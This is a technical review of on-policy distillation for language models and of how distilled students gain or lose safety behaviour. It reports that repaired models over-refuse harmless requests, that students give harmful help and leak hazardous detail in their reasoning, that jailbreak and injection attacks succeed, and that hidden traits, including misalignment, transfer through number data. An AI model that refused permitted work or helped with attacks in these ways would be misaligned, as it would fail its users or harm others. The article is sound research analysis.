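The method needs no checker or reference answers, so it can train on questions that reinforcement learning can't. But it needs the teacher's probabilities, not only its text, and it is simplest when both models split text into tokens the same way.

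For a question $x$ and an attempt $y$ by the student $S_\theta$, with $T$ as the teacher, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim S_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}\big(S_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The student comes first in the divergence, which is the direction that resembles reinforcement learning. An exact calculation covers the whole vocabulary, about 152,000 tokens for Qwen3, so many programs use only the most probable tokens or only the token the student wrote. In that last case, the signal for token $y_t$ is

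$$a_t = \log T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log S_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

*Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) shows that $a_t$ takes the place of the advantage in reinforcement learning. Unlike GRPO's advantage, $a_t$ varies from token to token.

Suppose the question is 20 − 3 × 4, and the student writes one intermediate number and then the answer, each as a single token. The correct attempt is "12" then "8". The student subtracts first to get "17", then multiplies by 4 to get "68". Assume only two tokens are possible at each position, "17" or "12" at the first and "68" or "8" at the second.

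| Token written | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Signal $a_t$ | KL at this position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 | 1.14 |
| 68 | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.12 | 0.04 |

About 96% of the loss falls on "17", where the mistake occurred. GRPO would have penalized both tokens equally, and only if another attempt in the group had succeeded. Ordinary distillation would have shown the student "12" followed by "8", but not what to do after writing "17". The example also shows a weakness, which is that the signal for "68" is positive because "68" is the natural next number after "17".

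The method is older than the current reasoning models. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) credits Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD), which Agarwal and colleagues published in 2024, with formalising it. MiniLLM, by Gu and colleagues, appeared the same year and used the same direction of the KL divergence. Alibaba then made the method a standard part of training its small models.

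### Qwen3's comparison from one distilled checkpoint

Alibaba trained five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, in two phases. In the first, each student imitated a larger model's answers, some with reasoning traces and some without. In the second, the student wrote its own answers, and Alibaba trained it to match the next-token probabilities of Qwen3-32B or the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3.

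To test the second phase, Alibaba started from an 8B checkpoint that had finished the first phase. It trained one copy with reinforcement learning and another with on-policy distillation, both on mathematics and programming questions.

| Measure | Distilled checkpoint | After reinforcement learning | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2024, pass@64 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
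| AIME 2025, pass@1 | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| AIME 2025, pass@64 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
| MATH-500 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 97.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| GPU hours for this phase | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better than reinforcement learning in every comparison and used a tenth of the GPU hours. The reinforcement learning run doesn't look weak. NVIDIA's 7B model started from almost the same AIME 2024 score, 55.5%, and finished at 69.0%, close to this run's 67.6%.

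The test in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* shows that distillation works better than reinforcement learning as a second phase of training. Both copies of the model had already learned from a larger model's answers, so neither had direct reinforcement learning, and the result does not show which method a developer should apply to a base model. The report's conclusion that distillation from advanced teachers "significantly outperforms reinforcement learning in performance and training efficiency" is therefore broader than the test supports.

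The GPU hours also exclude those used to train the teacher. Each student saves 16,120 GPU hours, so if a teacher's post-training took as many GPU hours as R1's, a developer would have to train ten such students to make up for it. The omission is reasonable for Alibaba, which wanted its large models as products anyway.

Alibaba takes the pass@64 gains as evidence that the teacher's probabilities expand what the student can explore. The gains are consistent with that, but they amount to one extra problem out of 30 on each year's AIME, which could easily be luck.

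Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, studied the same question using eight student-teacher pairs and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On-policy distillation raised pass@1 in all eight pairs, but in mathematics it lowered pass@1024 in three pairs out of four.

| Student | Teacher | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
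|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base after GRPO | 73.3 | 65.4 |
| DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B | Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 87.5 | 83.5 |
| DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B | JustRL-DS-1.5B | 87.5 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning on mathematics | 79.2 | 83.5 |

The score with the largest number of attempts rose by 7.2 to 17.8 points in the two programming pairs and the two pairs that answered factual questions, so a loss of coverage is possible but not inevitable.

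Pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls because the two measures give different weight to hard problems. On a test of two problems, for example, training might raise the success rate on one from 50% to 70% and lower it on the other from 0.5% to 0.1%. Average pass@1 then rises by 9.8 points. With 256 attempts, the student almost always solves the easier problem both before and after training, but its chance of solving the harder one falls from 72% to 23%, so average pass@256 drops by about 25 points. Ge and colleagues prove that such a reversal can occur during training even if the teacher is more accurate than the student on every problem, because an update that helps with one problem changes the parameters for all of them.

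On-policy distillation therefore shows the same pattern that Yue and colleagues found with reinforcement learning. The choice of teacher matters for a developer who cares about pass@k, and Ge and colleagues offer a way to choose before training. Their score measures which of two candidate teachers rates the student's correct attempts further above its wrong ones, with weights that depend on the number of attempts. It picked the better teacher in 148 of 177 comparisons.

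### When the teacher goes along with a mistake

The small positive signal for "68" illustrates a problem that gets worse as the attempt gets longer. After the student makes an early error or starts repeating itself, the teacher's most likely continuation may carry on the error or repetition. The two models then give similar probabilities, so the loss is low and the student learns almost nothing from the rest of the text.

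In *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation*, Xin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found long stretches of low divergence in more than 60% of the attempts they sampled. Agreement can also mean the student is reasoning well, so they checked whether these stretches contributed to learning. The model's parameters eventually moved in a direction much closer to that of the updates from the text before such a stretch than to that of the updates from the stretch itself or the text after it.

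Their remedy is to stop an attempt once the average divergence over a sliding window has stayed low for long enough, with a threshold set from recent attempts. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher and two students below 2 billion parameters, this cut the average attempt from 1,480 tokens to 596. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose only from 30.27% to 31.08% (the 2.66% gain in the abstract is relative), so the shorter attempts are the more important result. However, 1,480 tokens is already short. A model that writes 10,000 tokens often recovers from its own mistakes, and stopping it early might remove the recovery along with the error.

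It is also unclear how recent the student's attempts have to be. According to the subtitle of *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026), distillation on stored student attempts is often better. If so, a developer could generate the attempts once and have the teacher grade them in a single pass, which would make training much simpler.

### Students that outscore their teachers

A student that matched its teacher's probabilities exactly could do no better than the teacher. Yang and colleagues get around this by rewriting the objective. Take any third model $R$ as a reference. Then

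$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim S}\big[\log T(y) - \log S(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim S}\left[\log\frac{T(y)}{R(y)}\right] - \mathrm{KL}(S \,\|\, R),$$

because $R$ cancels out. On-policy distillation is thus a form of reinforcement learning. The reward is high for text that the teacher finds more probable than the reference does, and a penalty keeps the student near the reference.

The two terms normally have equal weight. Yang and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor $\lambda$, which changes the ideal student to

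$$S(y) \propto T(y)^{\lambda}\, R(y)^{1-\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda$ above 1, the student's target differs from the reference in the same direction as the teacher does, but by more. For example, if the reference gives the better of two tokens a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 80%, a $\lambda$ of 1.25 makes the target 85%.

The tests used Qwen3 students with the reasoning mode switched off. The scores are averages over four mathematics competitions, and the baseline is the student's score before training.

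| Student | Teacher | Teacher's score | Student before | Distillation on traces | On-policy distillation | On-policy with λ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | The same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics | 46.0 | 15.4 | not run | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| 4B | Two such copies, one for mathematics and one for programming | 46.0 | 15.4 | 44.3 | 46.4 | 47.7 |
| 4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 59.7 | 15.4 | 35.1 | 42.6 | 45.3 |
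| 1.7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 59.7 | 8.8 | 13.5 | 23.1 | 25.4 |

The student surpassed its teacher, by about 2 points, only when the teacher was a copy of itself. The extra training doesn't explain the margin, since 100 further steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher's score only to 46.9, while the student reached 48.0 after 50 steps of distillation. But Yang and colleagues chose 1.25 after trying several values on the same tests, which favours their method slightly. At 1.5, scores fell and training could become unstable. Both students stayed far below the larger teacher.

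The 4B model also learned less from the 30B teacher than from its own trained copy, even though the 30B teacher scored almost 14 points higher. A teacher's closeness to the student can evidently matter more than its strength, as it did for students trained on traces. Contrary to Alibaba's result, the 4B model in the same rows scored higher after reinforcement learning (46.0) than after on-policy distillation from the larger teacher (42.6, or 45.3 with the higher $\lambda$). Yang and colleagues didn't match the compute of these runs, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that on-policy distillation doesn't always beat reinforcement learning, even with a much stronger teacher.

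These gains are weak evidence of new abilities. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives a score of 73.8% on AIME 2024 for the same 4B model with its reasoning mode on. With that mode off, Yang and colleagues measured 21.5% before training, 58.0% after reinforcement learning and 62.7% for the best student. Alibaba's test allowed longer answers, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but much of the improvement probably consists of reasoning the model could already do in its other mode.

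### Weaker models as teachers

The difference between two models can also guide a student that is larger than either of them. Yu and colleagues built an artificial teacher for Qwen3-8B from the logits of three models:

$$T = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z_{\text{8B}} + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})\big),$$

where $z_{\text{8B}}$ comes from the untrained student, $z^{+}$ and $z^{-}$ come from a better and a worse small model, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. If the 8B model is undecided between two tokens, and the better small model favours one of them by a logit more than the worse one does, the artificial teacher gives that token 73% at $\alpha = 1$. The small models' shared errors cancel out in the subtraction.

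Yu and colleagues tried three pairs of small models, again with reasoning mode off. The scores are averages over four mathematics competitions and three programming tests.

| Better and worse model | Better model, mathematics | 8B student, mathematics | Better model, programming | 8B student, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (student before training) | – | 17.0 | – | 57.6 |
| 4B after and before reinforcement learning | 48.8 | 51.8 | 61.5 | 60.9 |
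| 4B and 0.6B, both without further training | 14.9 | 23.0 | 54.8 | 58.8 |
| 4B with a correct hint and with a wrong hint | 14.9 | 18.4 | 54.8 | 58.7 |

In the last row, the better model's scores are for the 4B model without a hint.

The largest gain came from a teacher much stronger than the student. After reinforcement learning, the 4B model scored 48.8 in mathematics, almost three times the untrained 8B student's score. The experiment shows that a developer can run reinforcement learning on a small model and transfer the result to a larger one, the reverse of the arrangement in DeepSeek's experiment. The artificial teacher did this better than the 4B model alone, which raised the student's score to 46.5 with ordinary on-policy distillation.

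Only the other two pairs are weaker than the student. The pair of untrained models added 6.0 points in mathematics, and the pair with hints added 1.4. The hints require a correct solution to each question, so that version relies on outside knowledge. As with Yang and colleagues' students, part of the gain may come from reasoning that Qwen3-8B already does in its reasoning mode, where it scores 76.0% on AIME 2024.

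### NVIDIA's recipes of 2026

Alibaba's recipe uses on-policy distillation to transfer ability from a large model to a small one. In its 2026 reports, NVIDIA uses it mainly to merge specialist models. Reinforcement learning in one field can weaken a model in another, so a developer can train a separate specialist for each field and then distil them all into one student.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) places on-policy distillation in the middle of a long training sequence. NVIDIA starts with supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning on following instructions and then on a mixture of tool use, science questions and answer formats. It then distills from several experts to combine their skills and limit the damage from the earlier stages. Finally, it returns to reinforcement learning, first on human preferences, then on long documents, programming contests and software engineering.

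*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) reports that NVIDIA trained Super with reinforcement learning and then on-policy distillation, in which the student answers a question and the expert model for that subject scores each token. Lightning had no on-policy distillation stage. According to Yu and colleagues, DeepSeek also trained specialists and merged them to make DeepSeek-V4, at the scale of a trillion parameters, so the approach isn't limited to small models.

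When a developer merges experts in this way, the teacher doesn't have to be larger than the student. Its advantage comes from reinforcement learning in one subject, and distillation only transfers that advantage to a shared model. NVIDIA also found that Super's scores improved at different speeds, and that some peaked within a few steps and then declined. A developer who stops training at the best point for one subject may therefore stop too early or too late for another.

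## What distilled students keep and lose of safety training

A mathematics score doesn't show whether a student will refuse to help with a cyberattack. A distilled student could learn such refusals from its teacher's text, or keep those it learned before distillation. DeepSeek's students had less opportunity for either than readers might expect from their teacher's name, because their reasoning traces came from a model that hadn't yet had its safety training, and five of the six students started from base models, which had no safety training to keep.

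### What follows from the order of R1's training

DeepSeek waited until the end of R1's training to train it to avoid harmful answers. The last round of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek rewarded helpful and harmless answers only in the final 400. The harmlessness reward came from a separate network, which DeepSeek had trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. This network scored the whole response, including the reasoning.

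By then, Dev2 had already generated the students' reasoning traces. Its reinforcement learning had used only questions that a rule could check, so the students learned to reason from a model that had never been rewarded for being harmless. DeepSeek doesn't state this conclusion, but it follows from the order of the training stages in *DeepSeek-R1*.

The inference doesn't apply to the general samples in the distillation set. Some came from the fine-tuning data of DeepSeek's chat model, V3, and may include refusals. DeepSeek doesn't list safety among the samples' topics, so the number of refusals is unknown and could be small. The inference also assumes that a student learns caution only from text that shows it, which may not be true of every trait.

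Even the finished R1 wasn't especially cautious. DeepSeek tested it on 1,120 questions about discrimination, crime, harm and ethics, and GPT-4o judged 25.2% of its responses unsafe, compared with 17.6% of V3's. DeepSeek's online service adds a filter that checks conversations for risky keywords and sends suspicious ones to V3 for review. The filter cut R1's unsafe responses to 8.5% but raised its refusals from 5.6% to 27.3%. It isn't part of R1's weights, so a student can't inherit it by imitating R1.

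### The student that had safety training to lose

Only DeepSeek's 70B student started from a model with safety training, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so it is the only student for which a before-and-after comparison can show a loss of safety. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison. The scores below are percentages, and higher scores mean safer or more helpful.

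| Test | Prompts | What counts as success | Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench, based on laws and company policies | 5,694 | No help with the harmful request | 52.9 | 46.0 |
| Cyberattack techniques | 377 | No help with the attack | 27.1 | 22.3 |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 500 | No help with the misuse | 70.4 | 43.2 |
| Phishing conversations | 200 | No phishing attempt | 4.0 | 0.0 |
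| Instructions hidden in other text | 251 | Attack fails | 74.9 | 61.0 |
| Jailbreaks, or disguised harmful requests | 810 | Attack fails | 17.9 | 25.4 |
| XSTest, harmless requests that sound risky | 250 | Full answer | 96.8 | 94.8 |

The student did worse on six of the seven tests. The largest loss was 27.2 points, on misuse of a code interpreter. The AIR-Bench result is unlikely to be due to chance, given the number of prompts. The cyberattack result is less certain because the difference is 18 prompts out of 377. The phishing test shows little about distillation because the original model already attempted the attack in 96% of conversations.

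Distillation evidently weakened some kinds of refusal much more than others in Zhou and colleagues' tests. On AIR-Bench, the student was more than 20 points less safe than the original model on security risks, but 11 points safer on hate and toxicity. It also resisted about 61 more of the 810 disguised requests in the jailbreak test, which contradicts their conclusion that distillation lowered safety "consistently in all the safety tests". Zhou and colleagues saw reasoning models notice a hazard while working through a request, which may explain why the student did better on some disguised ones.

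A model can also reveal harmful information in its reasoning before refusing in its final answer. In one example, R1 considered ways into a computer network and then declined to help, so anyone who could read its reasoning received some of the information the answer withheld. On AIR-Bench, 46.0% of the student's final answers were safe, but only 40.4% of its reasoning was. R1 shows a similar gap, with 51.6% of its answers and 48.5% of its reasoning safe, even though its harmlessness reward covered both.

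### Small students compared with chat models

Students that started from base models have no safer earlier version, so researchers compare them with chat models of similar size. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) sorted reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters into three groups by training method and paired each model with an instruct model. Lower is better in every row of the table.

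| Measure | Instruct models | Fine-tuned on traces | Distilled from a stronger teacher | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.7 | 41.9 | 20.3 | 31.4 |
| Toxicity, instructions forbidding it | 13.5 | 40.9 | 13.8 | 20.9 |
| Stereotyped replies, neutral instructions | 4.9 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 14.4 |
| Refusals of harmless moral questions | 0.5 | 82.7 | 32.0 | 15.8 |

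The distilled models were about as toxic as the instruct models but gave twice as many stereotyped replies. They also refused 32% of harmless moral questions, so they weren't simply more willing to answer everything. They did better on a privacy test, disclosing personal data in 5.1% of cases after seeing examples of refusals to disclose it, compared with 22.4% for the instruct models.

The models in the two middle columns all learned by imitating written reasoning, so the large differences between the columns must come from the models and their training data. The same kind of training can therefore make a student much more toxic or hardly more toxic at all.

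Kini and colleagues compared DeepSeek's 1.5B student with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but DeepSeek had started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model, so the student never had the instruct model's safety training. The results can help a user choose between the two models, but they don't show what distillation removed.

The paper's summary combines results from different groups of models, so no single model is known to show all the declines it lists. Safety on HADES, a set of adversarial requests, fell from 80% for instruct models to 20% for distilled ones. The toxicity scores come from the models fine-tuned on traces, and the stereotyping scores come from the reinforcement learning group.

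The reinforcement learning column doesn't test direct reinforcement learning either, because one model in that group, DeepScaleR-1.5B, appears to have started as DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B student. The paper measured nearly equal KL divergences from Qwen's instruct model for the two on toxicity prompts (346 for DeepScaleR and 357 for the distilled student), which fits this history.

None of these studies measures the safety of a small model trained with reinforcement learning straight after pretraining. DeepSeek's safety tables omit R1-Zero and the 32B model that the company trained with reinforcement learning alone. Shenfeld and colleagues' results on forgetting suggest that reinforcement learning would preserve an instruct model's refusals better than training on another model's traces would, but they didn't measure refusals. A base model would have no refusals to preserve, and a reward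 for correct mathematics doesn't directly train it to refuse.

### Forgetting, missing examples and greater ability

A distilled student may give more harmful help than its starting model because fine-tuning weakened its tendency to refuse. Another possible cause is that it was never trained on good responses to harmful requests. It may also refuse as often as before but give more useful answers when it complies.

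A student can forget how to refuse only if it could refuse before distillation. The best evidence of such forgetting comes from students that already had safety training. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distilling these students on ordinary, harmless instructions made them better at their tasks but more willing to comply with harmful requests. The prompt template, the fixed text placed around each request, could make this worse. The experiments used LoRA and no mathematics or reasoning data, so they don't show how much long reasoning traces would weaken refusals.

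The 70B student probably also forgot some of its safety training, but forgetting may not explain its whole loss. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 separately from the same base model, so R1 never had V3's full safety training to forget. Yet in Zhou and colleagues' test of code-interpreter misuse, R1 was safe in 49.6% of cases and V3 in 82.2%, a larger gap than the one between the 70B student and Llama. A reasoning model can be much less cautious than its chat counterpart without having forgotten anything, perhaps because its training emphasised completing technical tasks.

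Evidence on missing safety examples comes from students that started from base models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) studied DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B, which refuses some harmful requests. On some prompts, the first sentence of its reasoning determined whether it refused, and opening sentences with similar meanings could lead to opposite outcomes. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B behaved similarly. The two students had base models from different companies but learned from the same samples, so those samples probably taught them to refuse and made their refusals unreliable. Some of the refusals could also come from pretraining.

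*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) also suggests that students learned some caution from the samples. On average across the six students, distillation lowered accuracy at identifying risky content by 2.17% but made harmful responses less common. If the comparison used the checkpoints DeepSeek started from, five of the six had no safety training, so even a few refusals among the general samples could have reduced harmful responses. The average doesn't show whether harmful responses became more common in the 70B student.

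Adding safe answers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned students on R1's own safe responses, but the students still produced harmful ones. The study found five risky patterns in the reasoning before R1's safe answers, including failure to recognize that the request was dangerous, and the students imitated this reasoning too. Removing every sample with a risky pattern would have left only 6.6% of the data, so the study looked for ways to get better reasoning from the teacher.

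Researchers can measure greater ability only on requests that both models answer. Zhou and colleagues did this on AIR-Bench, scoring how helpful the answers were with two reward models, which are networks trained to predict how people would rate a response. The distilled 70B model's harmful answers scored higher than Llama's, and R1's scored higher than V3's. The difference in refusal rates can't explain the higher scores, because the comparison included only unsafe answers.

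The reward model scores may overstate the danger, however. Zhou and colleagues describe the reasoning models' answers as more detailed and better structured, and good presentation may raise a score even when an answer contains little that would help someone cause harm. The phishing test measures skill more directly. On a scale from 0 to 5, Llama averaged 1.61 and the student averaged 1.96, and most of the difference came from better rapport with the target. Both scores are low, and Llama-3.3 also graded these conversations, including its own.

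The evidence supports all three explanations but doesn't show how much each contributed to the 70B student's loss. An experiment could fine-tune two copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one on mathematical traces alone and the other on the same traces plus a fixed number of carefully reasoned refusals. Comparing both copies with the original would show how much caution the traces removed and how much the refusals restored. Scoring only the requests that every copy answered would measure the effect of greater ability separately.

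### Restoring refusals with safety-minded traces

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes several attempts to restore safety in reasoning models through further fine-tuning on responses to harmful requests. DirectRefusal uses short, standard refusals, which can restore safe behaviour but may substantially reduce reasoning ability. SafeChain uses long, safety-focused reasoning traces from a stronger model, and STAR-1 uses a small, varied set of filtered examples. SAFEPATH trains the model only to begin its reasoning with a short reminder about safety.

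These repairs can make a student refuse too much. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compared DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B with two repaired versions. The original refused 1.6% of harmless XSTest requests, while the version trained with STAR-1 refused 36.4% and the one trained with SAFEPATH refused 41.2%. Both versions were better than the original at refusing harmful goals that a model had to infer from scattered pieces of text, but neither did so reliably. A benchmark that counts only harmful answers would show this improvement but not the increase in refusals of harmless requests.

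Training on another model's refusals can even make a student less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained three students on refusals written by OpenAI's o1-mini, and all three became easier to jailbreak. When the study trained them on only simple refusals, jailbreaks succeeded about 7 points less often than before training against Llama-3-8B and about 2 points less often against Qwen3-8B, but about 7 points more often against Gemma-2-2B. Better data fixed most of the safety problem, but all three students still lost accuracy on GSM8K.

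The loss of reasoning ability seems to depend partly on which model writes the safety examples. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the student write its own refusals in response to an added instruction, uses another model to remove unsafe ones, and fine-tunes the student on the rest. This preserved the student's reasoning ability. When DeepSeek's distilled model was trained on Qwen3-8B's safety data instead, its safety improved by 25.3%, but reasoning scores fell in every pairing in which models of similar size learned from each other. These results match what Shenfeld and colleagues found for ordinary skills.

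A student that writes its own safety traces can use only the caution it already has. A stronger teacher could offer more, but *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that students who learned a teacher's safety reasoning still fell short of the teacher, and more capable teachers didn't always leave a smaller gap. The students also reasoned inconsistently about the same requests, and the paper traces some of their unsafe answers to habits from the base model. Its remedy is to generate several answers and discard those that most resemble the base model's behaviour. This made the students safer with little loss of general ability, even after GRPO, but every reply takes more computation.

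On-policy distillation may let a student copy a teacher's refusals more selectively. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher adjusted so strongly towards refusal that it declined nearly all of 805 harmless requests. The student learned useful caution from this teacher without also learning to refuse excessively.

### Whether distillation without permission removes safeguards

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training on answers from its Claude models without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said that models distilled this way "lack necessary safeguards" and could spread dangerous capabilities, especially if their developers release the weights.

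The post reports no safety tests of any model trained on Claude's answers. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping others from copying its models, and it uses the accusations to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. The claim may still be right, but it needs evidence from other sources.

Studies of DeepSeek's students support part of the claim. Anthropic says the three companies mainly sought reasoning, programming and tool use. Text on those subjects would probably contain few refusals, and a student can learn a teacher's skills without learning when the teacher would refuse. The students also couldn't copy safeguards that operate outside the model, such as filters on a company's service.

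The same studies give no reason to think that a student's safety depends on whether its developer had permission to distil the teacher. DeepSeek distilled its own model into the 70B student, and the student still became less safe on most of Zhou and colleagues' tests. Anthropic notes that companies routinely distil their own models, and those students would face the same risk if they were trained only on reasoning traces. An authorised developer may find it easier to add safety data to the training set or use the teacher's probabilities, but an unauthorised one can still train its own model to refuse after distillation.

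DeepSeek gave R1 safety training. In the company's own tests, 25.2% of R1's responses were unsafe without the external filter, compared with 22.0% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The scores for GPT-4o and Claude include any filters their companies apply. R1 came out more than a year before Anthropic's accusations, and Anthropic doesn't say which models were trained on Claude's answers, so these results can't show how that training affected safety.

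Anthropic's warning about released weights has stronger support. When DeepSeek added jailbreaks to its test questions, R1 gave unsafe responses to 85.9% of them without the filter and 4.3% with it. Zhou and colleagues used a different set of jailbreaks, which succeeded against R1 73.9% of the time. The rate depends on the test, but both results show that the model itself has weak protection. Anyone who runs the released weights can leave out the filter. That risk comes from releasing a model whose safety depends on an external system, whether or not the model was distilled.

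## Traits copied through traces and traits produced by rewards

Developers can test for refusals, but a small model can also acquire traits that nobody intended or looked for. Distillation can copy these traits from the teacher, sometimes through text that shows no sign of them. Reinforcement learning can produce them when the reward is flawed or leaves some behavior unmeasured.

### A preference hidden in numbers

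Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the hidden kind of copying in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with openly released models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The experiment has five steps.

1. The researchers give a teacher a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, that tells it to love cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
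3. A program discards any completion that contains something other than numbers and separators.
4. The researchers fine-tune a student on about 10,000 of the remaining examples, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names the animal its teacher favors, even though it trained only on numbers. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in 50.4% after training on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves. That was the best result among several adapter sizes. The method also worked with Gemma 3 but not Llama 3.1.

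A student can pick up harmful traits in the same way as a harmless love of wolves. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues also passed on misalignment, a general tendency towards harmful answers, through numbers, code and reasoning traces. Reading the traces and removing the bad ones may therefore not stop a student from picking up its teacher's faults.

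### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same parameters as their teacher. Under suitable conditions, imitating the teacher's outputs moves such a student in a direction aligned with the teacher's own change, according to the summary in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026).

A toy model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, shows why. Both parameters start at 0. The model's output on number prompts is $a + b$, and its liking for owls is $a$. Training the teacher to like owls raises $a$ to 1 and leaves $b$ at 0, which also raises its output on number prompts to 1. A student with the same starting point is then trained to output 1 on number prompts. Both parameters affect that output equally, so gradient descent raises them equally and stops at $a = b = 0.5$. The student now has half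 the teacher's liking for owls, although none of its training examples mentioned owls. If a third parameter $c$ controlled the student's liking for owls instead, the same training would leave $c$ at 0.

The general argument has the same form. If the teacher's parameters have moved a small distance $\Delta$ from the shared starting point, its outputs on a prompt have changed by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each output responds to each parameter. One small step of gradient descent towards those outputs, with squared error as the loss, moves the student by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is positive and sets the size of the step. Then

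$$\Delta^\top\left(\eta J^\top J \Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0,$$

so the step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about. The argument needs the same starting parameters for both models, and it doesn't say how large the effect will be.

The theorem doesn't cover DeepSeek's small students, because they started from Qwen and Llama models, while their teacher, Dev2, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base. Cloud and colleagues' experiments are also somewhat reassuring, since the preference for owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls*.

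DeepSeek fine-tuned Dev3 from V3-Base on Dev2's traces, so any hidden traits in Dev2 could pass more easily into R1 itself than into the six small models. Some of the most effective recipes for on-policy distillation also use a teacher closely related to the student, in their case a trained copy of it. That resemblance makes it easier for the student to learn mathematics from the teacher, but also to pick up unwanted traits.

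### Transfer between different models

A shared starting point makes transfer likely, but transfer can happen without one. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of small base models on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, and compared them with control students trained on numbers from unbiased models. In the table, a student counts as a success if it gave its teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

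| Teacher and student | Successful students | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, two model families | 14% | 2.5 |

The success rates in the lower rows are well above chance, but the typical gain is small. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to come after long training that damaged the student's ordinary language ability. So with number data, the starting model still makes a large difference.

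Ordinary prose seems to carry traits between model families more easily than numbers do. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, Draganov and colleagues (2025) used normal-looking text to transfer positive sentiment about Catholicism, New York City and Stalin from one family to another. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a suggestion that Cloud and colleagues' attempts to transfer traits between models mostly failed because they used numbers. R1's traces contain prose as well as mathematics, so the failed transfer between GPT-4.1 and Qwen is weaker evidence about DeepSeek's students than it first appears.

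Researchers also disagree about which kinds of training allow the effect. Nief and colleagues found it strongest with LoRA adapters of intermediate size and absent when they trained all the weights, and called it a fragile artefact. In *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank*, Feng (2026) replied that Nief's team had used one learning rate for every adapter size. Feng tuned the learning rate for each size and, given enough data, found transfer at every size and in full fine-tuning. Two passes over 25,800 different examples worked better than up to 40 passes over 10,000, so data variety mattered more than the number of updates. These results make it hard to treat the effect as peculiar to LoRA, though full fine-tuning on numbers needed up to a million examples.

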